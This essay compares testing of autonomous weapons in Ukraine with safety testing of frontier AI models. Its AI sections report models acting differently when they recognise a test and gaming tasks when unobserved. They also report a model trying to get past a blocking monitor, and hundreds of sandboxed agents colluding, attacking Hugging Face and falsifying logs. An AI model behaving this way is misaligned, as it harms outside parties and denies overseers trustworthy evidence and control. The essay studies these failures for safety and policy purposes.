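On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian officials and experts interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station and left the software to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026). A CSIS analyst called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

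The evidence of autonomy is fairly good. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and nobody detected radio signals from the group of about six. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer holding images of the terrain and code listing target types. But the evidence comes from one side in the war, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters saw two others.

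The fault lay in the drone's obstacle avoidance on the final approach, and a flight over a cleared range could easily miss it. Misidentification was probably not the cause. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly, and the operators had chosen a civilian petrol station themselves. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the developers had trained the drone in virtual reality. Combat revealed the fault, and three people died, but one crash cannot show how common the fault is.

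### Hit rates and their sources

The most widely quoted figure comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials, who want more such drones, and with manufacturers, who sell them. It also notes that users expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". A two-metre miss may be acceptable against a tank in a field but could kill civilians in a street.

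For the Bumblebee quadcopter, the figure is a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent. DroneXL (2026) traces it to a sales pamphlet.

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, is the best case for comparing test results with combat results. It hit with all 17 launches in a secret German army trial, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet. In combat it hit its target in 5 of 14 uses, or 36 percent, according to a Ukrainian document submitted to the German defence ministry. The newspaper Die Welt obtained the document, and Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises it. If the drone were equally likely to hit in both settings, the chance of all nine misses falling among the combat flights would be only about 1 in 10,000.

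With only 14 combat uses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the combat success rate runs from about 13 to 65 percent. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the test and combat rates, but the two sets of flights may have differed in drone version, crew training and type of target. According to the document, the combat failures were mostly due to technical problems, such as unstable video and limited ability to acquire targets, and not to Russian air defences.

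Helsing disputes the criticism. It cites hit rates close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and says Ukraine has approved the drone for frontline use (Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). Soldiers in a UNITED24 Media video put the rate at about 80 percent, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Helsing sells the drone, Ukrainian drone makers compete for orders, and the state-run UNITED24 Media has reason to show donated weapons working well. An outsider cannot settle the dispute without a list of every launch.

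None of these figures measures how often a weapon hits the wrong target, and no army or manufacturer appears to have published that rate for an autonomous weapon in Ukraine. A drone that hits an ambulance may be recorded as a miss, the same as one that misses a tank, or as a hit on a vehicle.

### Why the dangerous cases go missing

A loitering munition usually destroys itself along with its record of the attack. If it flies without a radio link, its operators may have no video either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that this makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny.

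In 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly tested ten quadcopters in what their users called "Terminator mode". Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, said that nobody could see the drones' video and that the drones would kill everything they saw. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)). Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show what each of the ten drones attacked.

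Suppose an army fires 10,000 munitions, later identifies what 6,000 of them hit, and finds that 12 of those attacked the wrong target. The wrong-attack rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.12 percent, if the other 4,000 were all correct, to about 40 percent, if they were all wrong. The upper figure is implausible, but the army cannot apply the rate from the identified strikes to the rest. Crews can identify a burning tank from the air more easily than a burnt-out car, so errors are probably more common among the unidentified strikes.

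The army could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the unknown strikes. If it examined 300 of the 4,000 and found 6 wrong, the overall rate would be about 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 percent. The sample has to be random because investigating only the strikes that are easy to reach would bring back the original problem.

Failures also go unreported because people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. The 2003 Patriot losses are well documented largely because the dead were allied aircrew and their governments investigated. When the victims live on the enemy's side, the enemy does the reporting, and it also has a stake in what gets reported. The Russian state outlet Vesti claimed that Hornets use AI to target civilian buses, but the drone designer it quoted said only that a bus might be hit (Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип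 наведения американских дронов Hornet*). Vesti gave no count of such attacks.

Even a complete record from Ukraine might mislead an army fighting elsewhere. Drones make movement near the front so dangerous that a large share of the vehicles on the road are probably military. A weapon with a high false-acceptance rate would make few wrong attacks there, as it would on a range with little civilian traffic. Software trained in Ukraine might also learn to treat vans as military transport. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit that CSIS describes, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. Treating those vehicles as targets may suit a road used only by soldiers, but it would be disastrous in a city where people still drive to work.

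### Fielding in stages

An army can reduce the harm from unknown faults by fielding a weapon in stages. It starts with a small area and one type of target, collects data, and allows wider use only after a review. For a munition that hunts radar trucks, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the army allows | What reviewers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The munition proposes targets in a farming district, and an operator approves or rejects each attack | How often it proposes a civilian vehicle |
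| 2 | It attacks alone, but only transmitting radars in a strip that civilians have left | How it copes with jamming, decoys and smoke |
| 3 | It attacks alone in the farming district | How often it attacks civilian vehicles |

Stage 2 resembles a test on a cleared range, except that an enemy is present, so most of the evidence for stage 3 has to come from stage 1. In stage 1, a wrong proposal harms nobody as long as the operator catches it. But stage 1 needs a working radio link, so it excludes heavily jammed missions, where the army most wants autonomy.

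Ukraine has taken some steps of this kind. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that it tried an interceptor against a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, with 95 percent of the process automated and one click left to the operator. A Shahed is a sensible first target because it is distinctive and Ukraine's airspace is closed to civilian airliners. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has a five-step plan that runs from terminal guidance to full autonomy. But as CSIS describes them, the steps add abilities to the drone without making each one conditional on a safety review.

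Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the weapon, preferably under a rule agreed in advance. If the rule were to stop after the second wrong attack in 500 missions, a munition that makes one wrong attack in 1,000 missions would trigger it about 9 percent of the time, and one that makes one in 100 would trigger it about 96 percent of the time. The rule depends on wrong attacks being reported, however. If the army hears of only one in five, the less reliable munition would trigger it only about 26 percent of the time.

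Armies already hold back weapons that perform badly. Ukraine reportedly paused further HX-2 orders after take-off problems in frontline trials (European Pravda's *Media*, 2026), though Helsing says that orders are growing. Commanders quickly notice when a drone fails to take off, but they have less reason to notice, or complain about, one that flies and strikes reliably but picks the wrong vehicle.

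### Turning combat use into a test

For combat use to count as a test, the army would have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure and then record, for every launch:

- the software version and the limits the commander set, including launches that ended in a crash or a lost drone;
- the objects the weapon considered, including those it rejected, with their scores;
- its position, the jamming it met and its last images before impact;
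- what it actually hit, as judged by someone outside the unit and the manufacturer;
- who else was nearby, and any later report of civilian harm.

The list of launches matters most because nobody can calculate a rate without it. It is also the easiest to compile, since a unit knows what it launched even when it never learns the result.

The weapon's own records are harder to obtain. The drone could send a short burst of data before impact, but jamming may block the signal, and transmitting may reveal the drone. A second drone could film the strike, at extra cost. A memory chip that survives the explosion would land in enemy territory, so an army would have to encrypt its logs and might still never recover them. Ukrainian investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted.

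Current practice falls well short of this. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that countries' learning from the war remains "largely unstructured and fragmented".

### The dispute over learning in combat

Supporters of early fielding argue that waiting also kills people. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers" (Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He added that Ukraine has used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that picks its own targets, but has not mass-produced the drone. Some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to have AI, since an artillery shell cannot identify what it is about to hit. Supporters can also point out that no test range has a real enemy,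 so some learning in the field is unavoidable.

Opponents reply that the people under the drones become test subjects without their consent. A patient in a drug trial can refuse or drop out, and outside monitors can stop the trial. The three people at the petrol station had no such protection. Friendly soldiers may also not know that an experimental weapon is searching near them. The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that attack without human involvement, and international law calls for a legal review before a weapon is used.

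On its own, the consent objection would apply to every weapon, because civilians never consent to any of them. It is stronger when an army exposes people to a risk partly to learn something it could have learned more safely. Letting an operator reject the software's bad proposals, or running the software on an unarmed drone, would often provide the same information without the deaths.

The argument from delay depends on the error rate. Suppose fielding a munition now would save ten soldiers a month, the army would fly 200 missions a month, and each wrong attack would kill three civilians. At one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, about one civilian would die every two months. At one in 20 missions, 30 civilians would die every month. An army that has not measured the rate cannot know how many civilians would die for the soldiers it saves. At either rate, civilians would bear a risk taken to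 protect soldiers.

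## Safety testing of frontier AI models compared

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also have to decide whether to release a model without having seen everything it might do. Their tests need precautions too, because a model that can break into computers might do so during the test. But many of these models can distinguish a test from real use, and nobody has reported a weapon that can.

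### From closed tests to wide release

Testing starts in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public account of testing that model, describes several kinds of simulation. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model could not reach a real network, and other language models simulated the output of every tool it used. In OpenAI's own mental health tests, simulated users responded to the model over a long conversation.

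Dangerous-capability tests measure how much serious harm a model could help someone cause. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

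Developers then widen access in steps. OpenAI let its own staff use Astra only after running alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, and it restricted that use at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company releases one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI also continues testing after release by monitoring all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

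These precautions can hide behaviour in the same four ways as those on a weapons range.

| Effect of the precaution | Weapon on a range | AI model in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the trigger | No television van in the valley | No real internet and no other agents |
| Interrupts the behaviour | The monitor turns the munition round | A filter blocks the action |
| Alters the system | A transmitter replaces the warhead | The tested version has different safeguards from the released one |
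| Removes the consequences | The round does not explode | A simulated customer loses no money and never complains |

Testing an altered system is less of a problem for AI developers than for weapons testers. Test ranges add safeguards that the weapon lacks in combat, but OpenAI runs its alignment tests with the product's safeguards switched off, so the released product should be safer than it appears in those tests.

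Safety tests of frontier AI models can also examine what happens after an interruption. One OpenAI test begins just after a second model, which checks commands for safety, has blocked an action. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. When a drone test is interrupted, the flight usually has to end or at least change course.

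### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Testers can add a missing television van to a test once they think of it. But if a model detects the test itself, they can include every relevant condition and still not see how the model would behave in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best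 overall score was 0.83, and the best score on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task was 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. They also found that putting the same five questions to every model, as Needham's team had done, could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as closer to real use than other transcripts, so scores may partly reflect writing style.

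Open models, which anyone can download, show the ability too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an independent replication on 37 of them.

All these studies asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model that answers correctly when asked may not consider the question otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted. Counting how often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower bound. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent by the end. But some models rarely mention it, so researchers can also look for unstated recognition with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes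 and found that a model may recognise many existing deception tests as tests.

Developers have started to discount their own results when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests designed to elicit blackmail and other crimes from a model. The model's output had often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real emergency.

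The problem has since grown. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, investigators read the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

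### What recognition does to behaviour

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to change whether the model classifies the situation as a test and keep the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it classified a situation as a test. A line in the instructions calling the scenario an evaluation made the marker more common, and a line saying it was not an evaluation cut it almost to zero. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test deployed models. The experiment shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models react, because the researchers trained the reaction into this model.

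peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar on released models. The task gave the model a tempting way to cheat, and in half the comparison its instructions opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls this a tentative result from a couple of days' work, and it covers a single task. Still, a developer who ran only the labelled version would have concluded that Fable 5.2 cheats about a fifth as often as it did without the label.

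*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that internal signs that a model recognizes a test don't necessarily predict whether it will mention the test or how much its output will change.

Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions the test is only a partial remedy. Suppose that in 1,000 test runs, a model mentions the test in its output in 400, detects it without mentioning it in 300, and mistakes the other 300 for real use. It misbehaves in 4 percent of the runs it mistakes for real use and in none of the others, so testers see 12 bad runs.

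| Runs counted | Bad runs | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| The 600 with no mention of a test | 12 | 2% |
| The 300 the model took for real | 12 | 4% |

Testers can calculate the first two rows, but only the third predicts how a model behaves in real use. To calculate it, they would need a reliable way to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so.

A better remedy is to make the test nearly identical to real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn while another AI simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge then compared real and simulated versions of tasks and tried to pick the real one. It chose Astra's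 simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

The simulated tasks imitated the original work well, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The rate in the original work, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76 percent. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unvoiced awareness might explain some of it.

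### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a cybersecurity test at OpenAI did real damage outside the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models working on their own over many steps, on a benchmark in which they try to break into practice software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models and data. Most seem to have been looking for information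 about how the benchmark would score them.

The containment failed despite a recent warning. Agents had gained unauthorised access to an internal OpenAI service in June, and in early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the service with a fresh copy and restarted on 7 July. By the next evening agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, when many agents stopped for reasons METR could not establish, and ended the next day after the company locked the rest out.

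The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and a few held back from particular steps, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began joined it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Effective containment would have hidden this behaviour, which is the most awkward fact for a comparison with weapons. An isolated agent could still have tried to cheat, but hundreds could not have organised an attack, and METR judges that together they reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. The invented Blue and Red defences raised the same problem, since testing each side separately did not show how the exchange would grow. OpenAI could have looked for this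 behaviour without weakening its sandbox, by putting many agents together inside a sealed one with an imitation outside world to attack.

Testers also can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is. The agents in this incident were aware that they were being tested, and trying to pass the test led them to behave worse.

METR's findings also have limits. The investigators spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they often found unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents under study had falsified, apparently in small trials. A log is good evidence only if the system under test cannot write to it, and the same applies to cognitive instrumentation that engineers add to a weapon.

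### A clean result on the next test

After the incident, OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks from the same benchmark. It planted a target outside the permitted area that an agent stuck on its task might attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, attacked the target in 55.4 percent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test or of the incident, so the result is some evidence that Astra had learned a general habit of staying within its task.

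*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about the grading in this test, largely about whether the task was meant to be impossible. Six days after publishing the system card, the company expanded its account of the limitations, noting that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

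AISI's tests of the same model support this, since Astra's perfect score in one test of staying within bounds did not carry over to them. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it.

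The 12 percent is harder to interpret for real use. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the result is much less worrying. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this point when OpenAI published the card.

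### Safety cases for frontier models

Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers should write safety cases, as aviation and nuclear power companies do. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe three arguments that a developer could make about a dangerous action:

- the model lacks the ability to do it;
- safeguards would prevent it;
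- the model would not use its ability that way.

The inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues take from Clymer's team, handles untested conditions best. A munition with fuel for 20 kilometres cannot strike a town 50 kilometres away, whatever its software does. Likewise, a model that cannot write a working cyberattack cannot launch one under any instructions. The argument holds only if testers brought out the model's full ability. Buhl and colleagues' example therefore leaves a margin for gains users might get from better tools and prompts over the following year, and requires a new safety case once models exceed that margin.

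Developers are becoming less able to argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra's cybersecurity ability, which it classes as "Critical", its highest level. Anthropic still made the argument in September for automated AI research, where it found Mythos 5.1 well below the level of its human staff.

Arguing that an AI model is safe because of its safeguards is like leaving a weapon's safety monitor on in combat. Testers attack the safeguards and report which attacks succeed. In the July incident, the agents' separate sandboxes all relied on one shared service, so several precautions should not be assumed to be independent.

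The third argument is that a model's good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Evaluation awareness weakens this argument more than the others. Li and colleagues say that any safety case built on a recognisable benchmark must allow for models behaving differently outside it. They recommend reporting how recognisable the benchmark is alongside its results.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a possible target, which is that the system has a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a record with no such event could support that claim only after about 30 million years of use. Nearly all the confidence would therefore have to come from the arguments, and nobody proposes to show that the target is met by testing alone.

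Published work has progressed somewhat since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces how both papers shaped later efforts. AISI has written a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and has sketched a safety case that relies on controls around a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks.

AISI has also worked on the hardest argument, which concerns behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company would try to sabotage safety research. It also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment, so readers can take that into account when interpreting the sabotage results.

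Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is probably the nearest thing to a developer's own case. It sets out specific ways in which a misaligned model could cause harm, then draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. No armed force has published anything similar about an autonomous weapon.

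### Where the comparison fails

Software tests are easy to repeat. Apollo Research, an outside tester, ran Astra through one simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17 percent. If a weapon failed at the same rate, a team that flew it on 200 sorties would have a 71 percent chance of seeing no failures.

Tests of language models can also be much closer to real use than weapon tests. Replaying a stored conversation loses very little realism because the model receives the same text it would in use, whereas a drawing of a bus in a weapon test differs from a real bus. This advantage shrinks when a model acts on the outside world through tools, because testers then have to simulate the tools' responses, as weapon testers do with the weapon's surroundings.

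Developers can often shut down their own models everywhere at once, but an army cannot call back a munition in the last three seconds of its dive. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic published their system card, following a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records the suspension). After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Withdrawal doesn't undo a break-in that has already happened, and nobody can recall an open model from the people who have downloaded it.

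When an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, the harm is also immediate. A chatbot's bad answer usually goes to a person who can ignore it, although that protection is disappearing as models take actions themselves. Some users attack AI models, but most want them to work, whereas an enemy studies a weapon to make it fail and will keep any weakness secret until there is a use for it.

All of these differences make the weapon tester's job harder. Evaluation awareness is the one large difference that makes it easier. If a munition behaves well around an empty bus on a range, testers need not wonder whether it did so because it had detected the test.

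### Will weapons learn to recognise a test?

A weapon's software can already behave differently on a test range without recognising that it is being tested. Shaya's networks identified vehicles partly from the ground around them, so a similar network might do better in familiar desert than in a town. Engineers can detect this dependence by changing the surroundings. A model that recognises tests is harder to detect, because it may respond to any sign that people are watching, including signs the engineers never thought of.

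A weapon could behave differently in tests only if its sensor data or orders contained clues that it was being tested, its software could interpret those clues, and it had learned to act on them. A small network that detects trucks meets only the first condition. A large model that reads mission orders and interprets camera images might also meet the second. It could detect that the streets are empty, that the trucks have no drivers, or that the boundary in its orders matches a well-known test range.

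Training could teach a model to act on these clues. Suppose developers penalise a model for crossing boundaries in simulations of the test range, but reward only hits in simulations of combat. The model could learn to keep to its limits on the range and ignore them elsewhere, without anyone intending it.

No public evidence shows that a weapon has recognised a test and behaved differently, and there are reasons to expect this to come slowly. A small munition has little power or space for a large model, so such models will probably reach planning software on the ground first. Recognising a test also doesn't have to change a model's behaviour, as Fable 5.1's nearly constant cheating rate suggests. But the newest AI models recognise tests best, and a weapons company can already download an open model with this ability. It would be unwise to assume that the difference between frontier models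 and weapons built around large general-purpose models will last.

Testers could check before any flight whether signs of a test, such as the range's name in the orders, change how an autonomous weapon behaves. They could run the same simulated attack many times with and without those signs and compare the results. A difference would show that the weapon's record on the range can't be trusted, whatever the cause.

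### What each field could borrow

Weapon testers could measure how recognisable their ranges are, even if the weapon has no awareness of being tested. They could give a classifier 1,000 video clips from the range and 1,000 from the field and calculate its AUROC. A score near 0.5 would mean that the classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. If the score were near 1, engineers would need to find out which features distinguish the range, which might be the lack of wrecks or the clean paint on the vehicles. Testers who use simulators could apply OpenAI's existing method of comparing real and simulated transcripts.

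They could also publish more. A system card for a munition could list the kinds of test, the number of runs, and which results testers distrust and why, without including the faults that an enemy could exploit.

AI developers could make their stop mechanisms as independent as a range's flight termination system. In a cybersecurity test, the stop mechanism and the log would run on separate machines that the agents have no network route to. Developers could also adopt a rule like the range's rule on hazards that planners cannot contain. After the outage in early July, such a rule would have required OpenAI to show that the new containment worked before launching tens of thousands of agents.

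The spaceflight practice of listing every difference between a test and the mission would work well for testing AI models. For example, a developer might record that it tested each agent alone although customers will run hundreds together, so the test could have missed harmful cooperation among them. The developer would then have to test agents in groups or explain why it had not.

Both fields need better records of near misses. METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The US Senate committee's draft would create a similar repository for autonomous weapons.

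AI testing could also benefit from an independent office like the Pentagon's test office, even one that is similarly reduced. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and METR could examine the July incident only because OpenAI invited it to.
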